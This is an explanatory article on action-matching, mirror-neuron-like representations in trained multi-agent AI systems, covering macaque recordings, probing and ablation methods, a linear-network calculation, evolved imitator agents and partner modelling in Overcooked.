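# Action-Matching Representations in Trained Multi-Agent Systems

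## What counts as an action-matching representation

An action-matching representation is activity inside a single agent that encodes an action in the same way whether the agent performs the action or observes another perform it. The agent can be an animal, a robot or a program that plays a game. The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1990s, a group at the University of Parma found cells in the brains of macaque monkeys that fired both when a monkey grasped a piece of food and when it watched a person do so. Neuroscientists call these cells mirror neurons. Researchers can look for the same property in the neural networks of artificial agents trained to work and compete with each other, but several other kinds of internal activity can be mistaken for it.

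### The macaque recordings

Di Pellegrino, Fadiga and colleagues (1992) recorded from the monkey premotor cortex, a region towards the front of the brain that helps prepare movements. Neurons in its lower forward part fire when a monkey grasps, holds or tears something. *Understanding motor events* reported that many of these neurons also fired when the monkey watched an experimenter put food on a table or take it from someone's hand.

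Four years later, *Action recognition in the premotor cortex* (Gallese, Fadiga and colleagues, 1996) gave the full description, based on recordings of 532 single neurons in two macaques. All were in area F5, the part of the premotor cortex concerned with hand and mouth movements. Ninety-two of them fired both when the monkey acted and when it watched a similar action, but not at the sight of food alone. One such cell did not fire when a raisin appeared on a tray. It fired as the experimenter's hand closed on the raisin, stopped while the tray moved towards the monkey, and fired again when the monkey took the food. It barely responded when the experimenter picked up the food with pliers.

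The finding's significance depended on ruling out two more ordinary explanations. First, a monkey usually sees its own hand when it grasps, so the neurons' response during grasping might have been visual. Gallese and colleagues therefore tested 14 of the neurons in darkness, and all 14 still fired. Second, the monkey might have been making tiny movements while it watched. However, recordings from hand and mouth muscles showed no activity during watching, and none of 49 neurons in the primary motor cortex, which controls movement more directly, fired either.

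The cells drew attention because F5 is a motor area, and during movement they behaved like any other F5 neuron. Their response to someone else's hand suggested that a brain might recognise an action by matching it to one in its own repertoire. Kilner and Lemon (2013), in *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons*, counted over 800 papers, of which only 25 reported quantitative recordings of mirror neurons in macaques. Those recordings had also found mirror neurons in the inferior parietal lobule (further back in the brain), in the dorsal premotor cortex, and in the primary motor cortex, where the early studies had found none. In F5, the share of neurons that qualified averaged 33.6%, but ranged from 9.8% to 49.8% and rose over the years. Kilner and Lemon attributed the rise to sampling, because later teams first selected neurons with motor responses and only then tested whether they responded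 to actions the monkey saw. A percentage of "mirror" units in a brain or a network therefore means little unless we know how the experimenters chose the units.

### From observation to action in an artificial agent

Suppose two agents, A and B, share a kitchen where either can pick up a pot. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) uses such a kitchen in Overcooked-AI, a simulated environment where two agents prepare and serve soup together.

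At each time step $t$, agent A receives an observation $o_t$, a set of numbers that describes what A can see: where B stands, say, and where the pot is. A's network combines the observation with its hidden state, the vector of internal activity that it carries over from the previous step:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The hidden state $h_t$ is A's memory, and the network uses it to compute a probability for each action open to A. A then samples its next action from those probabilities. Since the same vector receives information about B and is used to choose A's next action, a matching code could form there, but so could two unrelated codes.

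The function $f$ begins with random weights, which training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a reward, here for each soup, and training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. Nobody shows the agent the right move or tells it to keep track of its partner. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents this way in a shared environment, but Mon-Williams and colleagues trained only one of the pair and kept the partner's behaviour fixed. Imitation learning instead uses recordings that pair each observation with the action a demonstrator took, and training raises the probability that the network assigns to that action. Often the recording shows the scene from the demonstrator's own position, in which case the agent learns to copy without watching anybody.

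The numbers in a hidden state carry no labels, so researchers use linear probes to find out what information they contain. They run the trained agent, save its hidden states together with a fact of interest, such as whether B is holding the pot, and fit a simple classifier or regression that predicts the fact from a weighted sum of the numbers. They then test the probe on hidden states that were not used to fit it. Mon-Williams and colleagues used probes to predict how fast an agent's partner worked. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a baseline trained on random data, but they improved as the agent spent time with its partner. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. Researchers can test whether the agent uses it by ablation, which means removing the activity and checking whether behaviour changes.

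### Four things to keep apart

A *partner representation* is any information about another agent's behaviour that a researcher can read from an agent's internal activity. When B picks up the pot, A's hidden state changes in a way that a probe can detect. This pattern may have nothing in common with the one that appears when A picks up the pot.

Brains contain partner representations of this unmatched kind, so an animal can evidently track another's action with cells that have little or no part in its own. In *A causal role for frontal cortico-cortical coordination in social action monitoring*, Ninomiya, Noritake and colleagues (2020) had macaques take turns with a partner at choosing one of three buttons. Of 277 responsive neurons in the ventral premotor cortex, 92 responded more to the monkey's own action, 80 more to the partner's, and 105 about equally to both. In the medial prefrontal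 cortex, on the inner face of the frontal lobe, partner-preferring neurons were the largest group, at 100 of 215. In *Agent-based representations of objects and actions in the monkey pre-supplementary motor area*, Livi and colleagues (2019) studied another frontal region, named in the title, and found 88 neurons active only for the monkey's own reach, 15 only for the experimenter's, and 69 for both.

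A *partner-trait representation* encodes a lasting property of the other agent rather than its current action. If B is slow at chopping, activity in A may settle at a certain level over the first minute and stay there whether B chops, lifts the pot or stands idle. Mon-Williams and colleagues found this kind of representation. The partners in their study differed in how many time steps they had to wait between actions on each of two subtasks, and the probes recovered those speeds. This is good evidence that the agent represented its partner, but it doesn't show matching, because speed is not an action and the agent's own waiting time never varied, so it had no range of speeds to match with its partner's.

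In an *action-matching representation*, the pattern in A's network that distinguishes pot-lifting from other actions must also be the same whether A or B lifts the pot. Let $d_{do}$ be the difference between A's average hidden state when A lifts the pot and when A chops an onion, and let $d_{see}$ be the same difference when A watches B do these actions. A partner representation of these actions only requires $d_{see}$ to differ reliably from zero. An action-matching representation also requires $d_{do}$ and $d_{see}$ to point in much the same direction. If they are at right angles, A has separate codes for its own actions and B's. If they point in opposite directions, A has learned a counter-matching, in which seeing one action activates the code for a different one.

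Some invented units in A's network show how easily a casual test goes wrong:

| Unit in A's network | A lifts pot | A chops | B lifts pot | B chops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own action only | high | low | low | low |
| Partner's action only | low | low | high | low |
| Action-matching | high | low | high | low |
| Counter-matching | high | low | low | high |
| Any activity at all | high | high | high | high |
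| Trait ("B is fast") | high | high | high | high |

A researcher who recorded only pot-lifting would see high activity in the matching unit, the any-activity unit and the trait unit, both when the agent lifted the pot and when its partner did. Recording a second action would show that the any-activity and trait units do not match a specific action, and changing the partner would distinguish the two. The cells that Ninomiya and colleagues label mirror-type meet only the looser standard, because the label depends on who acted, not on which button the actor chose.

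The table also omits a unit that tracks only whether the pot is off the counter. Such a unit would produce the same row as an action-matching unit, because the pot leaves the counter whoever lifts it. The pliers test in the macaque work guards against this kind of false match. The experimenter grasped the food in both conditions, but the neurons responded mainly when he used his hand rather than pliers. A similar control in the kitchen would be a trial in which the pot rises with nobody lifting it.

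Recordings in monkeys confirm that activity during both doing and watching is a much weaker finding than a shared code. Jerjian, Sahani and Kraskov (2020), in *Movement initiation and grasp representation in premotor and primary motor cortex*, found that F5 represented grasping similarly in both conditions. Primary motor cortex did not, although many of its neurons were active in both. Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions*, found that only 67 of 240 premotor neurons active in both conditions ranked the different grips consistently across the two. Some cells even respond in opposite directions in the two conditions. In a sample of 31 F5 mirror neurons described by Kilner and Lemon, 17 dropped below their resting rate when the monkey watched.

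*Shared dynamics* are activity patterns in two interacting agents' separate networks that rise and fall together. They are found by comparing one agent's network with the other's, whereas matching is a relation between two conditions inside one network. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, measured shared dynamics in pairs of mice and in pairs of artificial agents. Their method finds a weighted sum of one agent's units and a weighted sum of the other's that covary as strongly as possible, then finds further such pairs, and counts those that correlate above chance as shared dimensions. In the artificial pair, an explorer earned reward for visiting new tiles and a chaser earned reward for colliding with the explorer. The two agents shared no network parameters. After training, they had significantly more shared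 dimensions than agents trained without reward for contact, and identical actions did not explain the result.

In the kitchen, A might clear a space on the stove each time B lifts the pot. A's activity for clearing and B's activity for lifting would then rise together, and a measure of shared dynamics would show a strong link, although A's network might have no common code for its own lifting and B's. Conversely, an agent watching a recording can match the action it sees with no second network running. *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the search for synchrony to language models, where the same caution applies.

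### The same movement or the same goal

Matching can be strict, where the seen and performed actions are the same movement, or broad, where they serve the same goal, even if the movements differ. A strict unit in A would respond when A or B lifts the pot with two hands, and not when either moves it another way. A broad unit would respond whenever either agent gets the pot onto the stove, whether by lifting or sliding it.

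Gallese and colleagues classed 29 of their 92 neurons (31.5%) as strictly congruent. One of these fired when the experimenter dug a piece of food out of a hole with an index finger and when the monkey did the same, but not when the monkey took food between finger and thumb. They classed another 56 (60.9%) as broadly congruent and found no clear relation in the remaining 7. Most of the 56 responded to more kinds of action when the monkey watched than when it acted. For example, a neuron might respond to the sight of both grasping and manipulating, but only to grasping when the monkey itself acted. Only three appeared to follow the goal regardless of the means, firing when the monkey grasped with its hand and when it saw the experimenter grasp with either hand or mouth. Researchers still disagree about whether mirror neurons encode the goal, the type of grip or the detailed course of the movement.

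Sometimes only a broad match is possible. In *Mirror Neurons in a New World Monkey, Common Marmoset*, the experimenter picked things up between finger and thumb, but marmosets always use the whole hand. The same limit applies to a robot with a two-pronged gripper that watches a human hand. Simulated agents raise the opposite difficulty, because two agents may issue the same command, such as "interact", while one lifts a pot and the other chops an onion. Researchers who claim a match therefore have to specify the level at which they define the action.

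### Claims about understanding and empathy

The Parma group's early claims went beyond matching. In *Premotor cortex and the recognition of motor actions*, Rizzolatti, Fadiga and colleagues (1996) proposed that mirror neuron activity represents the observed action and is the basis for understanding it. Gallese and colleagues used "understanding" in a fairly modest sense, to mean recognising that someone is performing an action, distinguishing it from similar actions, and using that information to act appropriately. Others have used the word more broadly. *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in "action understanding"* (Catmur, 2014) lists meanings that include perceiving an action, identifying its goal and working out the actor's intentions.

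The recordings do not supply the evidence that even the modest sense needs. Oztop, Kawato and Arbib (2006), in *Mirror neurons and imitation*, point out that the monkeys had no opportunity to show understanding through their behaviour. *Mirror neuron activity is no proof for action understanding* (2014) argues that a valid test has to measure neural activity and understanding separately, and that treating the first as a sign of the second is circular. In *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, Heyes and Catmur (2021) review brain imaging, brain stimulation and patient studies and conclude that the areas with mirror neurons help to distinguish types of grip but not to infer what the actor intends.

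Matching does not imply imitation, since macaques have mirror neurons but do not normally imitate. It is even weaker evidence of empathy. Oztop and colleagues doubt that findings about hands extend to emotions, partly because an infant can watch its own hand but not its own face, so the two kinds of matching would have to develop differently. Finding a matched code for pot-lifting in agent A shows how A encodes pot-lifting. We would need separate experiments to test whether A can tell why agent B wants the pot, or gives any weight to B's interests.

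### What a claim has to establish

Anyone who says that a trained system has an action-matching representation should be able to answer three questions.

It matters whether a match was predicted, because testing many units will turn up some apparent matches by chance. Consider a network with 256 units, the size of the chaser's, in which every unit responds when the agent lifts the pot. If a researcher tests each unit for a response to the partner's lifting at the usual 5% threshold, about 13 will pass even if the network contains no matching at all. Researchers who make a prediction beforehand, based on the training setup and theories of how mirror neurons arise, know where to look and what would count as failure.

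Verification requires evidence of a common code for acting and watching, not just activity in both conditions. One way to test for this is cross-decoding, in which a probe trained while the agent acts must also work while the agent watches. If a paper also claims that the code affects what the agent does, ablating the code must change the agent's behaviour.

An action-matching representation found in one version of a network, with one partner in one kitchen layout, needs testing again when any of these changes. Further training alters the weights, and a new partner or layout alters the inputs to the hidden state. The code can shift even within one action. In the macaques that Chatzimichail and colleagues recorded, a decoder trained at one moment of a reach often failed at a distant one.

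## Predicting from the training setup whether matching will arise

Before training starts, a researcher can check what an agent will see, which responses will earn reward, and how often the agent will perform an action while watching another agent do the same. Whether those facts are enough to predict matching depends on where matching comes from, and neuroscientists disagree about that. Some think natural selection favoured mirror neurons because they helped animals understand one another. Others think mirror neurons are a by-product of ordinary learning in animals that often see an action as they perform it. The two accounts lead to different expectations for an artificial network, and in a very small network we can calculate what should happen.

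### Adaptation or association

An adaptation is a trait that evolved because it helped organisms do a particular thing. Most early writing on mirror neurons implied that they are an adaptation for understanding action, but didn't spell out the argument. *Mirror Neurons* (Cook, Bird and colleagues, 2014) sets out the argument and rejects it. According to this argument, some ancestors of today's monkeys and humans had a stronger inherited tendency to develop mirror neurons. They understood others' actions better and so left more offspring, until nearly every monkey and human had the tendency. On this account, experience may help the cells mature, but the animal inherits the pairing between a seen action and the matching motor command. *Evolution of mirror systems* (2011) defends a modest version, in which the cells provide basic recognition of others' behaviour and wider brain systems supply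 any higher abilities.

Heyes (2010), in *Where do mirror neurons come from?*, argues for the associative account. In this account, the visual neurons that respond to a grasp initially have only weak, unsystematic connections to motor neurons. When a monkey watches its own hand take a raisin, the visual and motor neurons for grasping are active together, and the connection between them strengthens. Later, seeing someone else's grasp excites the same visual neurons, which now also excite the motor neurons, making them mirror neurons. The eyes, the motor system and the capacity to learn all evolved, but none of them evolved for the purpose of matching.

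The explanation is less simple for actions that an animal cannot see itself perform, such as facial expressions. *Imitation learning based on an intrinsic motivation mechanism for efficient coding* also raises this difficulty. Heyes suggests other sources of experience. Adults copy infants' facial expressions, people use mirrors, and a lip-smack sounds much the same whoever makes it, so the sound can link the sight of the action to the movement.

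This process does not favour similar actions. If an animal regularly sees one action while it performs another, it should acquire a counter-matching representation in the same way. Cook and colleagues point to macaque neurons that fire both when an experimenter puts food down and when the monkey picks food up. A laboratory monkey has many chances to learn that pairing, but the pairing has no obvious use in a system designed to put the observer in the actor's position.

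Both papers also insist that coincidence is not enough. Associative learning depends on contingency, meaning that one event must make the other more likely:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{see} \mid \text{do}) - P(\text{see} \mid \text{not do})$$

Suppose agent A lifts a pot on 100 of 1,000 time steps, and sees B lift a pot on 40 of those 100. If A also sees B lifting on 360 of the other 900 steps, A sees B lifting at the same rate whether or not A is lifting, so $\Delta P$ is zero and A should learn no association. If A sees B lifting on only 45 of the other 900, $\Delta P$ is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. Both cases have 40 coincidences, so a researcher who counted only these would miss the difference.

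### The evidence on each side

Supporters of the adaptation account rely on neurons that seem to track what an actor is trying to do. In one experiment that Heyes discusses, monkeys saw a hand reach behind a screen. About half of the mirror neurons that responded to a visible grasp also responded to the hidden one, provided that the monkey had first seen an object there. A mechanism for understanding actions should fill in the hidden part of the grasp. Heyes replies that learned responses generally weaken as a scene becomes less like those in which the animal learned, and that hiding the hand and removing the object both make it less similar.

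In another experiment, some neurons fired when a monkey grasped food to eat it, or saw someone do so, but not when the goal of the grasp was to place the food in a container. These neurons may have been sensitive to intention, or the container may have served as a learned cue, since it was present on every placing trial and absent on every eating trial.

Cook and colleagues add that the responses of many mirror neurons depend on details that a goal detector should ignore. In the studies they review, 64% preferred a grasp in one direction, 74% depended on the viewpoint, and 53% responded differently to actions within and beyond the watching monkey's reach. These figures are evidence against the idea that mirror neurons in general encode abstract goals. They are weaker evidence against the idea that mirror neurons are inherited, since natural selection could also have produced cells tuned to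 a viewpoint.

Experience clearly changes mirror neurons. After monkeys had often watched people use sticks and pliers, researchers found neurons that responded to the sight of tool use, which earlier studies of less experienced monkeys had not found. Both accounts allow experience some role, but results from people favour association more specifically, because brief training with mismatched actions can reverse the usual response. Heyes concedes that even these results do not prove that mirror neurons normally develop through learning.

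Mirror neurons in newborns would support the adaptation account, because newborns have had almost no chance to learn. Nobody had recorded any when Heyes wrote, and the indirect evidence from imitation was weak. Newborn macaques tested on five actions at four ages matched only tongue protrusion and lip-smacking, and only on the third day.

The two accounts can also be combined. Human infants like to watch their own moving hands, and if that preference evolved because it builds mirror neurons, the neurons would be both learned and an adaptation. Heyes thinks the preference, if it evolved at all, more probably evolved to improve control of the hands. The combined account can be true of a robot, because an engineer can point the robot's camera at its gripper so that it learns to match.

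### What the accounts imply for an artificial network

A network that starts from random weights has inherited nothing, so the adaptation account, taken strictly, applies only where an evolutionary search sets the weights or a designer builds the matching in. In those cases, matching should exist before the agent has any experience, and unusual experience should not easily undo it.

I think a looser reading, in which reward is the counterpart of natural selection, predicts matching in too many cases. It implies that matching will arise wherever an agent benefits from knowing what its partner is doing, but an unmatched representation of the partner could supply the same knowledge. Predicting matching also requires explaining what the agent gains from using the same code for its own actions and its partner's.

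Under the associative account, matching should arise if, during training, the agent tends to see others perform the same action it is performing, and counter-matching should arise if it tends to see them perform a different one. Imitation learning from recordings made from the demonstrator's own viewpoint should produce neither, because the recordings don't show anyone else's actions.

The prediction also depends on the learning rule. A Hebbian rule strengthens the connection between two units that are active together. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of conditioning, instead changes a connection in proportion to an error:

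$$\Delta V = \alpha(\lambda - V_{\text{total}})$$

Here $V$ is the strength of one cue's association with an outcome, $\alpha$ is a learning rate, $\lambda$ is the outcome that occurred, and $V_{\text{total}}$ is the outcome predicted by all the cues present. A cue that adds nothing to the prediction gains no strength, however often it coincides with the outcome. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, has the same form in a single linear layer, so such networks should be sensitive to contingency. Hebbian rules may still suffice in some settings. In *A computational approach towards the ontogeny of mirror neurons via Hebbian learning*, Weerts obtained mirror units that anticipate an action with a variant of Oja's rule, a Hebbian rule that stops weights from growing without limit.

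### A network small enough to solve

The following calculation is an original illustration, not a published result about mirror neurons. Agent A works in a kitchen with $k$ possible actions. At each step it receives one of $2k$ inputs, either an order card that calls for an action or the sight of agent B performing one. With $k = 4$, the actions might be lifting the pot, chopping, washing a plate and serving.

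A's network has two layers and no nonlinearity. The weights $W_1$ turn the input $x$ into hidden activity $h = W_1x$, and the weights $W_2$ turn $h$ into the outputs $y = W_2h$, one for each action. The hidden activity is $c_i$ when A sees card $i$ and $s_i$ when A sees B perform action $i$.

Suppose that A must copy B. Card $i$ and the sight of action $i$ then call for the same output, and the required map is

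$$W_2W_1 = [\,I \;\; I\,]$$

where $I$ is the $k \times k$ identity matrix. Many pairs of weight matrices satisfy this equation. Some use one code for card and sight, and others use two codes that happen to produce the same output. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, so we can ask which solution makes that sum smallest.

If $c_i$ and $s_i$ differ in some solution, replacing both with their average keeps the output correct, because $W_2$ maps both to the same response and therefore maps their average to it too. The replacement lowers the sum of squares by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert c_i - s_i\rVert^2$. The solution with the smallest sum of squares must therefore have $c_i = s_i$ for every action, which is a shared code.

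The saving is easy to check for $k = 4$. Separate codes need eight hidden units, with eight input weights and eight output weights, all equal to 1, for a total of 16. A shared code needs only four hidden units. Its eight input weights are about 0.84 and its four output weights about 1.19, which gives a total of about 11.3. For an angle $\theta$ between $c_i$ and $s_i$, the lowest possible cost is

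$$C(\theta) = \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,k}{\cos(\theta/2)}$$

This rises from 11.3 at 0° to only 11.7 at 30°, but reaches 16 at 90°. Weight decay therefore penalizes unrelated codes strongly but a slight mismatch only weakly, so a trained network may well end up with an imperfect match.

A standard result in matrix theory gives the minimum for any required map. The smallest sum of squared weights in a two-layer linear network with enough hidden units is twice the map's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values, the factors by which the map stretches its inputs along its main directions. The map $[\,I \;\; I\,]$ has four singular values of $\sqrt{2}$, which again gives 11.3. The same method covers other kitchens:

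| What the sight of B's action calls for | Required map | Lowest cost, $k=4$ | Hidden codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same action | $[\,I \;\; I\,]$ | 11.3 | Matching |
| A different action for each one seen | $[\,I \;\; P\,]$ | 11.3 | Counter-matching |
| A report on separate outputs | $\begin{bmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & I \end{bmatrix}$ | 16 | At right angles |
| Nothing | $[\,I \;\; 0\,]$ | 8 | No code for B's action |

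In the second row, $P$ is a permutation matrix, which reassigns the responses. If A must chop when B lifts the pot, the sight of lifting activates the code for chopping. Training penalizes this exactly as much as matching, so it does not favor similar actions, as the associative account holds. But the calculation differs from that account in that the card and the sight of B never appear together, and their codes merge only because they call for the same response. Heyes's lip-smack example, in which a common sound links sight and movement, comes close to this.

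Counter-matching is easy to miss when only some of the actions are measured. Suppose lifting and chopping swap responses, and so do washing and serving. The difference in hidden activity between seeing lifting and seeing chopping points exactly opposite to the difference between doing them. For lifting and washing, however, the two differences are at right angles. A researcher who recorded only lifting and washing would conclude that A has separate codes, so the measurement has to include all four actions.

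Agent A may also need to track who is acting. If we add an output that indicates "me" or "B", the simplest solution is for A to shift all its codes for B's actions away from the codes for its own actions by the same amount. The differences between the codes for different actions stay parallel, so A still has a matching code even though its hidden states for doing and seeing an action are no longer identical.

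The first row also implies that A's shared code might simply represent the response A is about to make. Recordings from the monkeys' muscles addressed a similar concern. The kitchen needs its own control, in which A sees B act at a time when A should do nothing.

### When the calculation misleads

*Spare capacity.* With only $k$ hidden units, the copying network needs all $k$ dimensions to produce its outputs, so two inputs that call for the same response must have the same code, with or without weight decay. Fully separate codes become possible at $2k$ units. Matching in a very small network may therefore result from having too few hidden units, while matching in a large one depends on some pressure to keep the weights small.

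*Large initial weights.* At each step, the gradient changes A's hidden codes only along directions that currently affect the outputs. With 100 hidden units and four outputs, the initial random activity stays unchanged in the other 96 directions on that step. If the initial weights are large, small changes can be enough to make the outputs correct, and the codes for card and sight remain mostly random and unrelated. Small initial weights leave less of this random activity, and prolonged weight decay removes it. Two networks with the same training data and perfect scores can therefore differ in whether their card and sight codes match.

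Many networks use rectified linear units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If inputs arrive one at a time and the units have no bias terms, the averaging argument still works. The codes with the lowest penalty for different actions are at right angles and contain no negative numbers, so no two actions can share a unit, and individual units should match individual actions. In a linear network, rotating the hidden activity doesn't change the penalty, so the match may be visible only across the whole population of units.

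With other nonlinear units, or with several inputs at once, the average of two working codes may not work, so the proof fails. Deeper networks that receive images also have to process a card and a moving body differently in their early layers. If matching arises at all in these networks, I expect it nearer the output.

### Agents that evolved to imitate

The earliest direct test of these ideas in artificial agents used evolution rather than gradient descent. Borenstein and Ruppin (2005), in *The evolution of imitation and mirror neurons in adaptive agents*, created a task that agents could master only by imitating and examined the networks that evolved, whereas earlier models of imitation had built the mechanism into the agent. Borenstein (2006) describes the work in detail in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Adaptive Populations*.

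The agents' world had four states and four actions, with one correct action for each state. The state changed at random at every time step, and the agent saw it 60% of the time. On 20% of steps the agent saw a demonstrator, who always performed the correct action. When the state was hidden, the agent had to refrain from acting, even if the demonstrator was in view. At the start of each life, the simulation reassigned the correct actions at random, so evolution could not fix them in the genome.

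Each agent had eight inputs, four for the state of the world and four for a simple image of the demonstrator's action. These fed seven hidden units and then four outputs. The genome specified each connection's initial strength, its sign, its learning rate and one of five learning rules: no learning, or one of four Hebbian variants. The plain Hebbian rule was

$$\Delta w_{ij} = (1 - w_{ij})\,o_j\,o_i$$

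where $o_j$ and $o_i$ are the activities of the sending and receiving units, and the factor $(1 - w_{ij})$ keeps the weight below 1. Connections changed throughout a life of 500 steps, without any reward signal. The simulation ignored the first 100 steps, scored the accuracy of the agent's actions on the rest, and averaged the score over 20 lives. The population of 200 reproduced in proportion to success, with random mutations.

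About half of the evolutionary runs produced near-perfect imitators. In the run that Borenstein describes, this took roughly 2,000 generations. The other runs seemed to settle on poorer solutions early. When Borenstein changed the correct actions halfway through a successful agent's life, the agent learned the new ones after a few demonstrations.

Borenstein counted a hidden unit as a mirror neuron if it was clearly active when the agent performed a particular action and when it observed that action, and inactive otherwise. In the agent that Borenstein analysed most closely, three of the seven hidden units met this criterion. These units are action-matching representations in the full sense, since they fired even when the agent watched without acting and so did not merely reflect its own output. They were usually less active when the agent only watched than when it acted.

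Activating one of these units while the agent could not see the state made the agent perform the corresponding action. Silencing the unit suppressed that action and sometimes led to a wrong one. The units therefore contributed to at least the agent's own actions.

Borenstein then ran the same agent through 1,000 lives to see which connections depended on experience. The connections from the world state to the mirror units ended with different strengths in different lives, while those from the image of the demonstrator hardly varied. The agent was born with the link between seeing an action and its internal code for that action, and learned when to perform the action. If the demonstrator's action activated a mirror unit while a certain state was visible, Hebbian learning strengthened the connection from that state to the unit. Later, the state alone could activate the unit and produce the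 action.

This partly supports each account. The agents inherited the match, as the adaptation account says, but selection favoured imitation and did not test understanding. They could not have learned the match, because they could not see themselves act and received no reward during life. The agents inherited what stayed the same in every life and had to learn the rest. If the simulation had also scrambled the images of the actions at each birth, the task would have been impossible.

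The calculation for the linear network would not have predicted this result. The agents did not have to act when they saw only the demonstrator. This case corresponds to the last row of the table, where the network with the smallest weights has no code for B's action. But the agents needed such a code because the demonstrator showed them which action belonged to which state. Predicting whether matching will arise therefore requires considering what an observation lets an agent learn, as well as what the agent must do at that moment. If the correct actions had stayed the same in every life, a network trained by gradient descent with weight decay should have learned to ignore the demonstrator.

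Borenstein and Ruppin wrote in *The evolutionary link between mirror neurons and imitation* that their model demonstrates a crucial role for the mirror system in imitation, but the thesis supports a weaker conclusion. Most of the evolved agents had mirror units, but usually not for every action, and a few successful imitators had no clear ones. Mirror units also had no clear effect on fitness. In the cases without single mirror units, Borenstein found that groups of hidden units represented the actions together. This fits the linear calculation, which also gave reason not to look only at single units.

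Network size may also affect whether matching arises. The network had seven hidden units, one fewer than the eight needed to give each state and each observed action its own unit. Borenstein acknowledges that this bottleneck may have encouraged units to serve both purposes. Repeating the experiment with 20 or 50 hidden units would show how much the result depended on the bottleneck.

A later simulation, *From Imitation to Action Understanding* (2008), used agents with bodies in a simulated world. These agents also had to imitate, and their networks also learned by Hebbian rules, with evolved learning parameters. Units with clear mirror characteristics evolved again. The thesis concludes that mirror neurons evolved in direct response to selection for imitation, and that their role in understanding came later. The simulations show that selection for imitation can be enough to produce mirror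 units. Testing whether it is necessary would require evolving a second population that benefits from recognising actions but never from copying them.

### Writing the prediction down

A researcher could use any of these factors to explain away a failed prediction, by saying that the network was too large, the initial weights too big, or the contingency too low. It is therefore better to commit to their values before training. The entries below show one way to do this for a kitchen where A must copy B.

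| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Actions, and the level that defines them | Lifting the pot, chopping, washing, serving; defined by body movement and effect, not by the command issued |
| What A can see | B's body and the objects, but not A's own body |
| What seeing an action calls for | The same action, but only after a light comes on |
| Contingency | $\Delta P$ for all 16 pairs of seen and performed actions, from a sample of training episodes |
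| Network and training | 64 hidden units, weight decay, small initial weights, five networks with different random seeds |
| Prediction | Matching in the hidden state, including on trials where the light never comes on |
| Measure | Similarity between each of the four "do" codes and each of the four "see" codes, after subtracting the average of each set |
| Comparisons | Five networks trained with swapped responses, which should counter-match; five untrained networks; trials where the pot rises with nobody lifting it |
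| Result that would refute it | The true pairing is the best one in fewer than four of the five copying networks |

The measure compares all 24 ways of pairing the four performed actions with the four observed ones. If the codes were unrelated, the true pairing would rank first in about one network in 24. It would rank first in at least four of five networks in only about one in 70,000 sets of five, so luck is a very unlikely explanation for a result that meets this threshold. The researcher should also check that all the networks perform the task well, because a network that never learned to copy B cannot test the prediction.

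The predictions should also cover the comparisons. If the true pairing also matches best in the networks with swapped responses, the common response cannot be the cause, and the researcher should look for visual features that the two conditions share. If it matches best in most of the untrained networks, the match comes from the inputs or the architecture. A pot that rises by itself should not produce the same code as B lifting the pot.

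One more kitchen would distinguish the associative account from the weight calculation. On some trials, A sees B's action together with the matching card. On others, A sees the card alone, and on the rest, A sees B alone and should do nothing. The correct responses stay the same throughout training. Because A sometimes sees B's action while performing the same action, a simple Hebbian learner should develop matching. A linear network trained by gradient descent should not, because the card fully predicts the correct response.

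## Choosing training conditions that make agents represent their partners

An agent cannot match a partner's actions to its own unless its network encodes the partner's actions. The training setup largely determines whether it does, and also affects what the network encodes about the partner, such as how fast the partner works, what it can see, or what it will do next.

### When a partner is worth encoding

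In reinforcement learning, knowledge about a partner earns nothing unless the agent acts on it. Let $z$ be the kind of partner that agent A has, $a$ a choice open to A, and $Q(a,z)$ the reward A can expect from that choice with that partner. The most A can gain by knowing its partner is

$$V = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\max_a Q(a,z)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_z\big[Q(a,z)\big]$$

The left-hand term is A's average reward if it makes the best choice for each partner. The right-hand term is its average reward if it has to make the same choice for all of them.

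Suppose half of all partners are quick at filling the pot and slow at serving, and the other half are the reverse. The pair makes 10 soups if B does the job it is quick at, and 4 if it does the other one. The average is 7 if A assigns the jobs without knowing which kind of partner it has, and 10 if A knows, so $V$ is 3. Now suppose a timetable fixes B's jobs, and A's own best moves are the same with either kind of partner. B's speed still affects how many soups they make, but $V$ is zero because knowing B's speed would not improve A's choices.

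$V$ measures the incentive to encode a partner, but what the trained network encodes may not match that incentive. A has to watch B for a while before it can benefit, so in a short episode it gains only part of $V$. A might also get the benefit without encoding B's speed, for instance by reassigning B whenever the pot stays empty too long. Even when $V$ is zero, a recurrent network's hidden state carries traces of recent observations, so a probe may still find some information about B.

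### An agent that assigns its partner's work

In the kitchen that Mon-Williams and colleagues built, the agent could make the usual moves and could also set its partner's current subtask, either putting ingredients in the pot or serving the soup. Its network was a gated recurrent unit, a standard recurrent network that learns how much of its old hidden state to keep at each step, with a hidden state of 128 units. Early in training, the agent earned some reward for filling the pot and cooking as well as for delivering soup.

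The partner used two pretrained networks, one for each subtask. During training, it waited 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps between actions. This waiting time set its speed and was chosen separately for each subtask. During testing, the waiting times were 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 steps.

The agent trained with varied partners outscored both a memoryless agent and a recurrent agent trained with one constant partner. It also tended to give each partner more time on the subtask that partner did faster. We would expect this if the agent had learned to tell its partners apart, but the reactive rule about empty pots could produce a similar pattern.

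The probes provide more direct evidence. Mon-Williams and colleagues recorded hidden states from episodes with 46 partners in five kitchen layouts, and trained separate probes for the partner's speed at each subtask. They compared the agent trained with varied partners to the single-partner agent and to a no-influence agent, which also trained with varied partners but could not assign their work. Probe accuracy rose during the episode for all three, and was highest for the agent with both varied partners and influence and lowest for the no-influence agent. The single-partner agent therefore encoded more about new partners' speeds than the no-influence agent did, despite having trained with only one partner.

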